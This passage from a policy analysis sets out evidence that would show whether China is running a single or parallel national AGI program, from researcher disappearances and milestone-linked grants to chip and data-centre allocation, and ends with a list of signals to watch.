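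Missing researchers would be another clue. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide matter to frontier AI, so the leading ones are well known to each other. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* found that published papers were enough to show who was working on general AI in China, with the greatest concentration around Beijing. If twenty well-known authors from several companies stopped publishing and attending conferences in the same year, their colleagues would notice.

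If only one company stops publishing, that is much weaker evidence of a national program, because businesses keep secrets from competitors. A halt in publishing will also become a less reliable sign as AI systems do more of the research, since a project could then make progress with fewer well-known researchers.

### Several teams with one goal

A parallel program doesn't need any of the steps marked "No" in the table, so their absence is almost no evidence against it. A parallel program would also look the same as an open market in the lists of competing labs.

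Three features would distinguish a national AGI program that funds several teams. The funder would set common milestones, such as passing the same test of general ability by the same date. It would also require the teams to share unpublished results and plan to drop those that fell behind. South Korea's contest publicly includes common milestones and the elimination of teams, though AGI is not its target.

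China already has a procedure for such contests. *China launches innovation task program targeting AI, robotics and key tech* (Ma, 2026) reports that seven government departments invited organizations in July 2026 to compete for 24 research tasks. The announced fields include humanoid robots, power equipment, industrial software and financial technology, so this contest is industrial policy. It would have been a parallel program if one task had been to build AGI, with several labs chosen to attempt it and a date for eliminating the slower ones. Officials could use the same procedure for AGI.

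Chinese labs share much of their work by publishing their models. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, calls Moonshot's Kimi K3 a member of the "China team", but anyone can download the 2.8-trillion-parameter model, including Moonshot's American competitors. A national program would be more likely to share results privately. If DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba all adopted the same unpublished technique within a few weeks, that could be a sign of private sharing, though engineers changing jobs could also have spread it.

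Common aims are weaker evidence of a national program than common milestones, because researchers who read the same papers can adopt the same goal without instructions. Liang Wenfeng wanted AGI before the state owned any of DeepSeek, and according to ChinaTalk, more and more Chinese scientists see self-improving AI as a promising route to it.

The accounts of listed labs are a good place to look for conditions on state money. Companies listed in Hong Kong generally have to disclose government grants, including conditions they have yet to meet. Large payments to both Zhipu and MiniMax that depended on the same technical milestone would be strong evidence of a parallel program. The state already invests in several labs whose founders want AGI, so a parallel program would be a smaller step for Beijing than a single one. But there is no public evidence that the money depends on progress toward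 AGI.

### What to watch

Unexplained delays in deliveries of Chinese transformers and generators are too ambiguous a warning sign to include. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that expects such delays if Beijing diverts the equipment to its own data centers. But demand for this equipment is high everywhere, which could also cause delays, and even a real diversion wouldn't show which lab would use the data centers.

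The events below would be more informative:

- DeepSeek's prospectus gives the state AI fund a veto over research or the right to set technical goals. This would show that the state can direct one leading lab, which is necessary for a single program but not sufficient.
- One lab takes over a carrier's largest new site without paying, or existing tenants have to leave to make room for it. This would support a single program, especially if a rival had offered to pay more.
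- Most of the H200s waiting in Hong Kong go to one lab whose competitors also asked for them. This would support a single program or a state-backed champion. An even division would support rationing.
- Well-known researchers from at least two rival labs move to the same state institute or disappear from public view within a few months. This would support a single program if they had not simply accepted better offers.
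- Several labs receive money for reaching the same AGI milestone, and those that miss it lose their funding. This would support a parallel program.
- Chinese labs stop publishing their models. This alone would support tighter export controls or commercial secrecy. If officials also made the labs give their models to one another, it would support a parallel program.
- Beijing closes little-used provincial data centers and weak local labs. This would support a campaign against waste, unless the chips and staff all went to one place.
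- Companies share more machines inside China after February 17, 2027, when the US deadline for licensing existing foreign data centers expires. This would support a response to scarcity.
- Chips become plentiful and one lab's share of them keeps rising even though its rivals are willing to pay. This would count against scarcity and in favor of a single program.
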